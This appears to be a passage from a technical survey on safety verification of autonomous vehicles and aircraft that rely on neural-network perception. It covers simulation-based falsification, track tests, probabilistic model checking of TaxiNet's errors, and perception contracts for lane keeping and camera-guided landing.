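The paper's 2019 journal version adds a second example, in which a network had to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The network learned from 800 images and classified 95% of another 200 correctly. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's lateral position by up to 4 m, its rotation, and the amount of red in the image. They found a cluster of errors in one corner of this three-dimensional space and an isolated error elsewhere. When they simulated the car with the misclassified images, it hit the cow in most cases.

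This example omits the perfect and always-wrong classifiers, so it tests the search over images but not the region of uncertainty. The cluster is the more worrying find, because the network may miss a cow with that combination of position, angle and colour in frame after frame.

### Scenic and VerifAI

Choosing three axes and writing a program to draw the pictures is a lot of work to repeat for every system. Seshia's group at Berkeley went on to build two general tools. One is Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, introduced in *Scenic* (2018). A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and each run produces a different traffic jam. The extended version, *Scenic* (2020), also covers how cars and pedestrians behave over time.

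VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) searches for the errors that cause crashes. It takes a scene from a Scenic program, runs it in a simulator, and computes the robustness value of the system-level specification. It can use that value to choose the next scene, and it stores every violation in a table for later analysis.

*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a car that must change lanes to get around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. The controller starts the lane change when the distance falls below 15 m. In a failing run, perception reported 14.5 m when the true distance was 30 m. The developers could retrain the network on such images or redesign the controller to cope with them.

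The perfect classifier of step 1 also helps find which component caused a failure. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft by camera. The aircraft met its requirement in only 55% of about 4,000 simulated runs. They then replaced the network's estimates with ground truth and reran the failed cases. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all of the failures.

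### From the simulator to a test track

The best evidence on whether failures found in simulation also happen on a real car comes from a project with the American Automobile Association's branch for Northern California, Nevada and Utah, and the electronics company LG. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, the driving system that Piazzoni and colleagues had tested with artificial errors. LG's simulator contained a detailed copy of the test track in Concord, California.

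In the test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway, and then continued. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre, so it could come as close as about 40 cm to the pedestrian without violating the specification.

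VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and 2% of them violated the specification. The team chose seven cases to test on the track. In simulation, two of these were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were comfortably safe. The team ran each case several times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
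| Safe, including marginal cases | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. If the team had picked cases at random and the track had matched the simulator's 2%, they would have expected about one unsafe run every two days of testing. Seven cases are too few for precise percentages, but the simulator clearly helped the team choose which cases to test.

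The simulator was much less reliable at predicting individual runs. In one case, the minimum distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track, a very near miss. In another, five track runs of the same test gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m. To check how much of this came from imprecise timing of the dummy, the team reran the simulations with the timings recorded on the track. The car's simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

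They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. Another came from a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth, the only one that ended in a collision, was a perception failure in which Apollo lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. A search confined to the perception network would have missed the other five.

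### Better searchers

Researchers compare falsification tools in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, mainly by how often a tool finds a violation and how many simulations it needs. Several tools learn an approximation of the system that takes little compute to run, and search that first. No tool is best at everything. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tool FReaK needed very few simulations in the 2024 competition but failed on two problems that a newer tool, based on decision trees, could solve.

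In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) let a language model choose the inputs. After each simulation, the model receives the robustness value and the system's outputs at the moment that determined that value. The method ranked first on 14 of 21 specifications from the 2025 competition, including two ties. For six of them, it found a violation on the first simulation in every run.

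The language model can find violations in fewer simulations because it uses the meaning of the inputs. One specification forbids a car from exceeding a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Random search found no violation in 1,500 simulations, whereas the language model immediately chose full throttle and no brake. A smaller model needed an average of 1.4 simulations when it was given the input names and the specification. When it was given only numbered inputs, it needed an average of 25 and failed in one run out of ten.

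The method found no violations for four of the specifications, although it was limited to 100 simulations while the other tools were allowed 1,500. Two of the four concern the car's gear. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness value often stays the same when the input changes, and the model then has no information about whether the new input is closer to a violation.

These benchmarks show that searching over throttle positions or starting speeds has become much more efficient. None of them includes a camera, however, so they do not involve the enormous space of images that compositional falsification addresses.

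### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not show that none exists, however good the search method is. Dreossi and colleagues accept this, and write that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

The paper's example shows how thin the coverage can be. It sets the link between pictures and physical distances by hand, and the published values all fit the rule that the distance in metres is 200 times the picture's position on the distance axis. The part of the region of uncertainty that matters lies between 30 and 60 m, which is only 15% of that axis, so about 150 of 1,000 evenly spread pictures fall within it. This gives roughly five values each for position, distance and brightness, all with one background and one kind of obstacle. The search could easily miss an error that depends on a particular combination of these values,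 and it could not find one that depends on rain.

The handmade link is itself a weakness. If a car drawn at 0.2 on the axis looks like a real car at 60 m but the link assigns it a different distance, the method attributes the error to the wrong starting condition and may classify a harmful error as harmless. Dreossi and colleagues reply that a simulator or image renderer can provide the link, since it draws each picture from a known physical state. The later work with VerifAI does this, so the objection applies mainly to the original example.

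They also suggest how to get from falsification to proof. One would have to prove which starting conditions are safe with the perfect and always-wrong classifiers, then cover the whole region of uncertainty systematically instead of sampling it. Mitra and colleagues describe later work in this direction by Ghosh and others, which replaces the network with a set of permitted errors and proves the system safe for all of them.

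A more modest aim is to estimate the probability that a run is safe. If 1,000 simulations drawn at random from a realistic distribution all pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of such runs are safe. A directed search that finds no failure in 1,000 simulations does not support the same conclusion, because it does not draw them from that distribution.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines such random tests with proofs. Its example is again an emergency brake, which uses the median of the distances measured by a radar, a laser and a camera. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy for vehicles above a certain width and the laser's accuracy when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median is either one of these two accurate readings or lies between them, so it is accurate however wrong the camera is. A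 proof covers these conditions, and the tests need to cover only the rest. For the same amount of computing, this gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at random.

Vin and colleagues note that the guarantee still applies only to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their three sensors are also simple models that add errors to the true distance and use no images.

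Errors found with simulated images may not occur with real ones. AlexNet, for example, may have missed the car in the middle of the desert highway because of how the program drew it. A real camera may also produce errors that no simulated image would reveal. The track tests do not settle how well simulated images predict real errors, because Apollo's obstacle detection there relied on laser data instead of camera images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) estimates the failure probability of an emergency brake and argues that realistic images may be unnecessary with a good enough error model.

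## An aircraft that taxis by camera: from measured errors to the probability of leaving the taxiway

Developers often already have the data for an error model, because they count a network's mistakes when they test it. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses such counts to calculate how likely an aircraft is to leave the taxiway. The aircraft steers with TaxiNet, the perception network in the experimental Boeing system that Fremont and colleagues tested earlier in simulation.

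TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading (the angle between the aircraft and the line). On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied, the estimates were off by an average of 1.2 m in distance and 7.9° in heading.

Boeing set two requirements for the whole system. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and within 35° of the line's direction because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle. TaxiNet's average errors are well below both limits, but we cannot tell from those averages how often the aircraft will exceed either limit.

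### From counts to probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues first divide each quantity into ranges. Heading has three: left, straight (within about 11.7° of the line) and right. Position has five bands, each 3.2 m wide: far left, left, centre, right and far right. They then compare TaxiNet's estimate with ground truth for every image and enter the counts in a confusion matrix. For heading, the matrix is:

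| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives the probabilities that make up the error model. For example, when the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet estimates "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The error model's size does not depend on the size of the network, and building it requires no model of the camera or the weather.

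TaxiNet chose the correct heading range for 70% of the images and the correct position band for 62%. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that it does better when the aircraft is heading left than right, and suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. A bias towards answering "left" is a simpler explanation that also fits the matrix. TaxiNet gave that answer for 4,360 images, although only 2,101 showed an aircraft heading left.

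### Joining the error model to the aircraft

The other parts of the system are a controller and a model of the aircraft's motion. The controller uses only the estimates:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
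| Right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

In the motion model, an aircraft that is heading straight and turns right moves one band to the right and is then heading right. From there, a left turn straightens it within its band, going straight takes it another band to the right, and a second right turn takes it past the 35° limit. An aircraft leaves the taxiway if it moves right from the far right band. The same rules apply in mirror image on the left.

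The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. There are 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of position and heading, as well as the error states. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that would make the controller send the aircraft from *s* to *s′*:

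P(*s* → *s′*) = Σ α(*s*, *y*), over every estimate *y* that leads from *s* to *s′*

Here α(*s*, *y*) is the measured probability that the network gives estimate *y* when the true state is *s*. The controller and the motion model are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the network. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts on the line, heading straight along it, would stay on it.

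A probabilistic model checker computes the exact chance that such a chain reaches a bad state. Păsăreanu and colleagues use one called PRISM and state the first requirement as a question:

P=? [ **F** (|distance from centre line| > 8 m) ]

**F** means "finally", so the formula denotes the probability that the aircraft is at some point more than 8 m from the line. Simulation would estimate this from many random trials, whereas PRISM adds up the probabilities of all possible runs. For runs of up to 30 steps, this calculation took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. Runs can be short because another part of the system sets waypoints along the taxiway, and the modelled system only steers the aircraft from one to the next.

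### Three steps by hand

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an extended version of the paper, includes the code. The first few steps can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and needs at least three wrong commands to leave the taxiway.

In step 1, the correct command is to go straight. The aircraft turns right if TaxiNet estimates the position correctly but the heading as left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is left of the line and heading straight or left, which adds 0.010. The total probability of turning right is 0.266, and the turn leaves the aircraft in the right-hand band, heading right.

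**Step 2.** The correct command is now to turn left. The controller instead sends the aircraft straight ahead if TaxiNet estimates that it is in the centre and heading straight (0.339 × 0.377 = 0.128), or on the right and heading left (0.660 × 0.107 = 0.071). A third combination adds 0.001. The aircraft therefore moves to the far right band, still heading right, with probability 0.199.

**Step 3.** The same kinds of error now have probabilities of 0.240 × 0.377 = 0.090 and 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.081. The aircraft goes straight ahead and off the taxiway with a total probability of 0.172.

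The chance of all three is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091, or 0.91%. The mirror-image route to the left adds less than 0.01%, so nearly all departures in the first three steps are on the right. This happens because TaxiNet is biased towards wrongly estimating that the aircraft is heading left, and the controller compensates by steering right.

The same method gives a 1.7% chance that the aircraft exceeds the heading limit within three steps.

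### Two ways to fix 211 images

The calculation also shows which of TaxiNet's errors cause the failures. In 211 images, the aircraft was heading right and TaxiNet estimated left. Suppose that retraining corrected all of these and changed nothing else. For comparison, suppose that it instead corrected 211 of the 2,139 images in which the aircraft was heading straight and TaxiNet estimated left. Repeating the three steps with the changed counts gives:

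| TaxiNet | Heading accuracy | Leaves the taxiway | Exceeds 35° |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 70.0% | 0.91% | 1.7% |
| 211 right-heading images corrected | 71.9% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| 211 straight-heading images corrected | 71.9% | 0.83% | 1.6% |

The two corrected networks have the same accuracy, but the aircraft is about 90 times as likely to exceed the heading limit with one as with the other. An aircraft already heading right exceeds the limit if it turns right again, and the controller almost never commands that turn unless TaxiNet has classified the heading as left.

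Păsăreanu and colleagues write that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking left of the centre line for right. This is nearly true for position, with eight such cases in 11,108 images, but not for heading. In this model, reversed headings account for much of the probability of leaving the taxiway.

Other errors lower TaxiNet's accuracy score without affecting safety. The controller gives the same command whether the estimate is "right" or "far right", so confusing the two never changes the aircraft's path. TaxiNet estimated "right" for 254 of the 629 images taken in the far right band.

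### A check on each image

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that uses rules to reject estimates that look unreliable while the network is working. An algorithm derived the rules by looking for patterns in the values of TaxiNet's neurons (its internal units) that go with estimates more than 1 m or 5° off. One rule consists of eight conditions on seven neurons. Checking them takes little time because the network computes these values anyway.

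If an image fails the check, the system takes another. After a set number of consecutive failures, it stops and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed.

| | All images | Images that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading accuracy | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Exceeds 35° within three steps | 1.7% | 0.76% |

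The last two rows come from the same hand calculation with the published probabilities, and assume that the system always gets an acceptable image eventually. Accuracy improves by only a few points, but both risks fall by more than half, mainly because the check happens to catch most of the worst errors. It rejects 18% of all images but 64% of the 211 with a reversed heading, which leaves 76 of those 211 images.

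The model of what happens after a rejection optimistically assumes that each new image passes with probability 0.821, regardless of the previous result, and that the aircraft stays where it is between images. With three attempts allowed, all three would fail only 0.179³ ≈ 0.6% of the time. But if an image fails because of a shadow or a low sun, the next one, taken a fraction of a second later, will probably fail too. In the extreme case where repeated images always give the same result, the system would have to hand over control 18% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the chance of handing over is very small, but this depends on the attempts being independent.

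Later work has tried other safeguards on the same model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same 15 states for a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway. A network outputs a probability for each position and heading, and the method calibrates these probabilities on recorded images so that the system can account for its own uncertainty.

### How precise the probabilities are

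The measured probabilities come from a limited number of images, so they could be somewhat off. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used a tool called FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure from the counts. They did this for runs of three moves, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and published the intervals as graphs without exact figures. The graph's scale ends at 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for exceeding the heading limit. The intervals are narrower with the run-time check than without it, even though the check leaves fewer images to count.

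The published intervals cover only the first three moves because FACT could not analyze longer runs within two hours. If PRISM treats the measured probabilities as exact, it can analyze 30 steps in a fraction of a second.

They also leave out errors that did not occur in the data. TaxiNet never estimated "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, so the model assigns that error a probability of zero. But zero errors in 2,101 independent images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.14%. Leaving out such an error makes little difference to a failure probability near 1%, but it could determine whether a system appears to meet a requirement of at most one failure in a million runs.

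### What the calculation assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two assumptions: the images are independent samples that represent the conditions of use, and those conditions do not change.

The first assumption is less strict than it sounds in one respect, because the model uses each row of the confusion matrix separately. Too many images from the centre line would distort the overall accuracy score but not the probabilities within a row. The images for each position and heading must still have the right mixture of light, weather and pavement.

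The Markov chain adds a third assumption, that TaxiNet's errors are independent from one frame to the next. The 0.91% is the product of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, which is correct only if each wrong command leaves the chance of the next unchanged. If the same glare caused all three errors, the aircraft could leave the taxiway on the right in up to 17.2% of runs, the smallest of the three probabilities. If the causes never occurred in the same run, it might not leave on that side at all in the first three steps. The confusion matrix would be the same in every case, because it does not record the order of the images.

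The model also makes simplifying assumptions. It treats errors in position and heading as independent, although the team notes that a single matrix for both would be more precise. It assumes that TaxiNet performs equally well everywhere within a band, so it gives an aircraft 1.7 m from the line the same error probabilities as one 4.7 m away.

Păsăreanu offers some replies in the slides for a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Run-time checks could reject unfamiliar images, and deliberately sampling unusual conditions could help with rare events. Even if the data are unrepresentative, the result is still an average-case analysis, and a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a reasonable minimum standard. A system that fails it needs more work, but one that passes could still be unsafe on a particular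 evening with a low sun. The slides also present a worst-case alternative, which derives conditions on the network's outputs from the system requirement instead of measuring error rates.

Boeing's engineers seem to have used the results this way. According to the 2023 paper, they cared more about trends than exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage, and they were using the confusion matrices to guide the retraining of TaxiNet.

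### Separate matrices for bright and dark

Two papers from 2025 address some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and counted the errors in each group separately. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones.

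The dark images also explain much of the bias towards "left". When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet estimated this correctly in 964 bright images and estimated "centre, heading left" in only 44. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and made that error 621 times, so the controller would turn a correctly placed aircraft to the right more often than keep it straight.

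Watson and colleagues build one Markov chain for each lighting condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed time, here 20 steps, and the model joins scenarios in sequence. For comparison, they also model pooled data, with the lighting chosen at random at every step. The aircraft starts on the line and heading straight with at least 90% probability, and they calculate the figures using the worst case for the remaining 10%. Failure means exceeding either limit.

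| Lighting over 40 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure of 31% is close to the average risk. The accuracy figures imply that a little over 40% of the images were bright, and if the same share of whole runs were bright and the rest dark, about 33% of runs would fail. But almost no run has a 31% risk, because the risk is about 3% in good light and 55% in the dark. An operator who knew this could restrict the system to daylight, but a single confusion matrix for all the images doesn't show this difference.

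The method summarises each scenario once, which avoids repeating the calculation for every sequence. For each starting state, the summary gives the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending in each state. In an example with two states, an aircraft that starts in the first has a 20% chance of failing, a 60% chance of ending in the first state and a 20% chance of ending in the second. An aircraft that starts in the second state has a 10% chance of failing. Over two such scenarios in a row, an aircraft that starts in the first state therefore fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The word "compositional" in the title refers to combining summaries in this way.

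Computing all the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds. After that, joining them into longer sequences took almost no time, whereas PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

The lighting may also change in an unpredictable order. Here, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's starting state that still holds after every scenario, bright or dark, unless the aircraft has failed. If each scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most ε, then *k* scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For TaxiNet they proved this with ε = 0.306. The resulting bound is valid but gives no assurance, since it is 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten. For bright scenarios alone they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 10% for ten scenarios.

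The conditions can describe the track instead of the light. A second case study models a small racing car that uses a laser scanner, with separate scenarios for straight track, left turns and right turns. From a good starting position, the car failed with a probability of up to 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns. It never failed on straight track of any length. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a car might be acceptable on a clockwise loop but not on an anticlockwise one.

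They add that the absolute probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", since the models are highly simplified. The designer also has to know which conditions to separate, and splitting the images by brightness may miss an effect of wet pavement. The models still treat frames within the dark scenario as independent. Real lighting also changes gradually instead of switching between two settings.

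### Error models with provable bounds

The other reply is to replace single probabilities with ranges. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study an emergency brake instead of TaxiNet. A network has to detect a stationary obstacle, and its chance of doing so depends on the distance to the obstacle. They aim for a conservative perception model, meaning that the safety probability computed from it is never higher than the real one.

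A model built from counts can fail to be conservative in two ways. The counts may be unrepresentative by chance, or detection may be much worse at one end of a distance range than at the other. The method handles both in three steps:

1. Divide the distance into bins, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each detection rate with a confidence interval. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are correct when there are ten bins, each needs a confidence level of 99.5%.
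3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls within each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount on both sides.

One of their experiments uses an artificial detector whose detection probability is known to be 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. Suppose one of ten bins covers 30 to 40 m and contains 1,000 images, half of them with a detection. The confidence interval is then about 45% to 55%, which excludes the true probabilities at both ends of the bin. Step 3 widens the interval by 24 percentage points on each side, to about 21% to 79%, which includes both.

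That is a very wide interval, and smaller bins only partly solve the problem. With a hundred bins of 1 m and 100 images in each, the curve hardly changes within a bin, but the sampling error is much larger. The interval near 35 m would still run from about 30% to 70%, and only more data could make it much narrower.

A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe run that these intervals allow. In the experiment, the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and had to stay more than 5 m away. The range from the full method contained the car's actual safety probability for every bin width tested, but without step 3 it did so only for very small bins. Cleaveland and colleagues also ran the method with a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA, and report that the models were conservative there too.

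They prove that the real safety probability lies within the computed range at the chosen confidence level. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes within each bin at least as much as the real detection probability does. The artificial detector easily satisfies this assumption because its detection probability follows exactly the type of curve that the method fits. A real detector could have a sudden weakness at one distance that a smooth curve would miss. The assumption largely held in their experiments, and they leave studying it theoretically to future work.

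*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also uses a confidence interval for each transition probability, instead of a single value, when it builds a model from data.

Intervals also help a little with errors that cluster in time. The model checker can use the worst value in the interval at every step, so the result covers a whole approach in bad light as long as the detection probability stays within the interval. It does not cover the earlier example of a detector that misses every frame in 5% of approaches, because the detection probability in those approaches is zero, which no interval around a measured rate of 95% would include.

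## Lane keeping and visual landing: deriving the errors a system can tolerate

The TaxiNet studies start with a network's measured errors and calculate how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Engineers can instead start with the requirement on the whole system, work out which network errors the controller and vehicle can tolerate without violating it, and use those limits as the network's specification.

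### A vehicle that must stay between −1 and 1

Suppose that a vehicle's offset from the centre of its lane is *x*, and that *x* must stay between −1 and 1. A network estimates the offset as *x* + *e*, where *e* is its error. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, so:

next offset = *x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*

The next offset is between −1 and 1 exactly when *e* is between *x* − 2 and *x* + 2. The errors that the system can tolerate therefore depend on where the vehicle is:

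| True offset | Permitted errors | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (left edge) | −3 to 1 | −4 to 0 |
| 0 (centre) | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 (right edge) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

At the right edge, the system can tolerate the network overestimating the offset by as much as 3, because the controller then steers back harder. It can't tolerate an underestimate of more than 1, because the controller would then steer the vehicle off to the right. A score based on the size of the errors would therefore be about twice as bad for a safe error of 2.5 as for an unsafe error of −1.2.

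A single bound for all positions has to work at both edges, so it can allow only errors from −1 to 1. That bound is easier to write down and test, but it would reject many networks that keep the vehicle in its lane.

The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it. The proof is that if the vehicle is inside the range and the error is a permitted one, the vehicle is still inside at the next step, and so on for every later step. This doesn't depend on how the errors are related in time, so the vehicle stays inside the range even if glare causes the same permitted error in a thousand consecutive frames. The TaxiNet calculations, by contrast, had to treat errors as independent from one frame to the next.

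### Correctness and conformance

A perception contract is an error model used as a requirement. If perception errors stay within it, the whole system is provably safe. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define it in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* as a condition on pairs of a true state and an estimate of it. When a pair meets the condition, a controller acting on the estimate keeps the machine inside its invariant.

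Using a contract requires showing that the system has two properties. Correctness means that the system is safe under every error the contract permits. Conformance means that the real network's errors stay within the contract in every state the vehicle can reach and under all the conditions it will operate in. Astorga and colleagues prove that a system with both properties is safe, provided the model of the vehicle's motion covers everything the real vehicle can do.

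Either obligation is easy to satisfy alone, but finding a contract that satisfies both is difficult. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all errors, but the vehicle may crash under it. A contract that permits no errors is correct for any controller that works with perfect information, but no real network conforms to it.

Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, and engineers have decades of experience proving things about them. Conformance involves images, and Astorga and colleagues write that it "cannot be formally proven", because nobody can specify which images correspond to which true state. They test it instead.

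### Lane keeping at 10 km/h

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives contracts of this kind for a simulated small electric vehicle. The vehicle travels at 2.8 m/s and must stay in a lane 4 m wide. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, finds the lane markings in the camera image. Other software uses the markings to estimate the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre, *d*, and the angle between the vehicle and the lane, *ψ*, and the controller steers based on both estimates.

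The team did not use "stay in the lane" directly as the invariant. They required that a combined measure of displacement and misalignment, √(*d*² + *ψ*²), never grow from one step to the next. They then built the contract in four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear relation between the true values and LaneNet's estimates, to capture its typical bias there.
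3. Around the fitted value, find the largest circle that contains no estimate that would make the combined measure grow.
4. Run LaneNet on at least 300 new images per cell and count the share of estimates inside the circle.

Step 3 makes the contract correct, and step 4 tests conformance. With the finest grid, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was close to zero where the vehicle was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which is the safest place.

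The one-dimensional example shows why. If the offset may never grow, the permitted errors at *x* = 0.1 run from −0.1 to 0.3, and at *x* = 0 the only permitted error is zero. No camera is that accurate, and staying in the lane does not require it. Hsieh and colleagues then used a looser invariant, which only keeps the combined measure below a fixed limit, and the gap in the middle disappeared. The cells that still scored badly were those in which the vehicle was near one edge and pointing further out, where the errors could actually take it out of the lane. A low conformance score can therefore come from an unnecessarily strict requirement as well as from a bad network.

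They found the same pattern with a farm robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. The robot must stay within 0.38 m of the middle to avoid hitting the plants. It must also stay within 30° of the row's direction to keep the row in view, because the network's estimates become very inaccurate beyond that angle.

### Contracts that fit the errors better

A circle permits equal errors in every direction, but the tolerance in the one-dimensional example is larger in one direction than the other. Astorga and colleagues replaced the circles with decision trees, which can describe much more irregular sets. Their program starts from 24,144 simulated images with known true states. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that permits all the harmless errors LaneNet made on these images. A solver then looks for an error that the tree permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one,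 the learning algorithm adds it as a counterexample and proposes a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds no such error.

One of the resulting contracts covers a vehicle that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Let *p* be the position error in metres and *h* the heading error in radians. Positive values mean that the estimated position or heading is further right than the true one. If *p* + *h* is below 0.163, the contract only requires *h* to be below 0.132, or about 7.6°. Otherwise, *p* + *h* must be below 0.415 and the estimate must meet one more condition.

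Neither error has a lower limit. If the vehicle seems to be much too far left, it steers right, as it needs to, and its maximum steering angle prevents it from turning too sharply. The table above shows the same asymmetry at the left edge. But nobody would find the thresholds by hand, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts.

The trees took about 95 seconds per region to compute, and the circles took 5. In regions where all of LaneNet's errors on the sample images were harmless, the circles included 95% of them on average and the trees included practically all. In regions where some errors were harmful, the circles included only 51% of the harmless ones, while the trees included all of them. The contracts are designed to exclude harmful errors, so LaneNet violates them in these regions, where they serve as targets for a better network.

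A contract can also expose a dangerous error during a harmless test drive. In one simulated scene, the vehicle was in the rightmost of three lanes and pointing towards the middle one. LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the controller kept the vehicle on course when it should have steered right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. A tester who watched only the vehicle would have passed the slow run, but the contract flags the error because it permits only errors that are safe at every speed it covers.

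### Finding the conditions in which landing is safe

When Hsieh and colleagues tested LaneNet only on two-lane roads, more of its estimates fell within the contract. Narrower conditions make a contract easier to meet, so one can look for the conditions and the contract together. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, following a 3° slope from 2.3 km away. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

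The search covered a range of ambient light levels and sun angles. In each round, the algorithm learned a contract from the network's errors in the remaining conditions and computed every position the aircraft could reach under that contract. If any of these positions lay outside the boxes, it split the set of starting positions into smaller ones, dropped the lighting conditions that seemed to be responsible, and tried again.

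After 12 rounds it had a contract under which the aircraft always stays inside the boxes. Of 40,000 sampled estimates, 92.4% were within this contract. Li and colleagues then ran simulated landings to check the result:

| Lighting | Landings | Met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the algorithm kept | 30 | 30 |
| Conditions the algorithm removed | 10 | 2 |

The network failed in nearly ideal ambient light when the sun was at about 14° to 23°, because glare washed out the runway. It worked with the sun at the same angle and much weaker ambient light, because the sun made up for the dimness. An operational design domain (ODD) defined only as "daylight" would therefore include the glare and exclude some safe, dim conditions.

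With starting heights of 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm reported a combination of starting positions and lighting from which the aircraft would leave the boxes. The aircraft left them in all 30 landings simulated from that combination.

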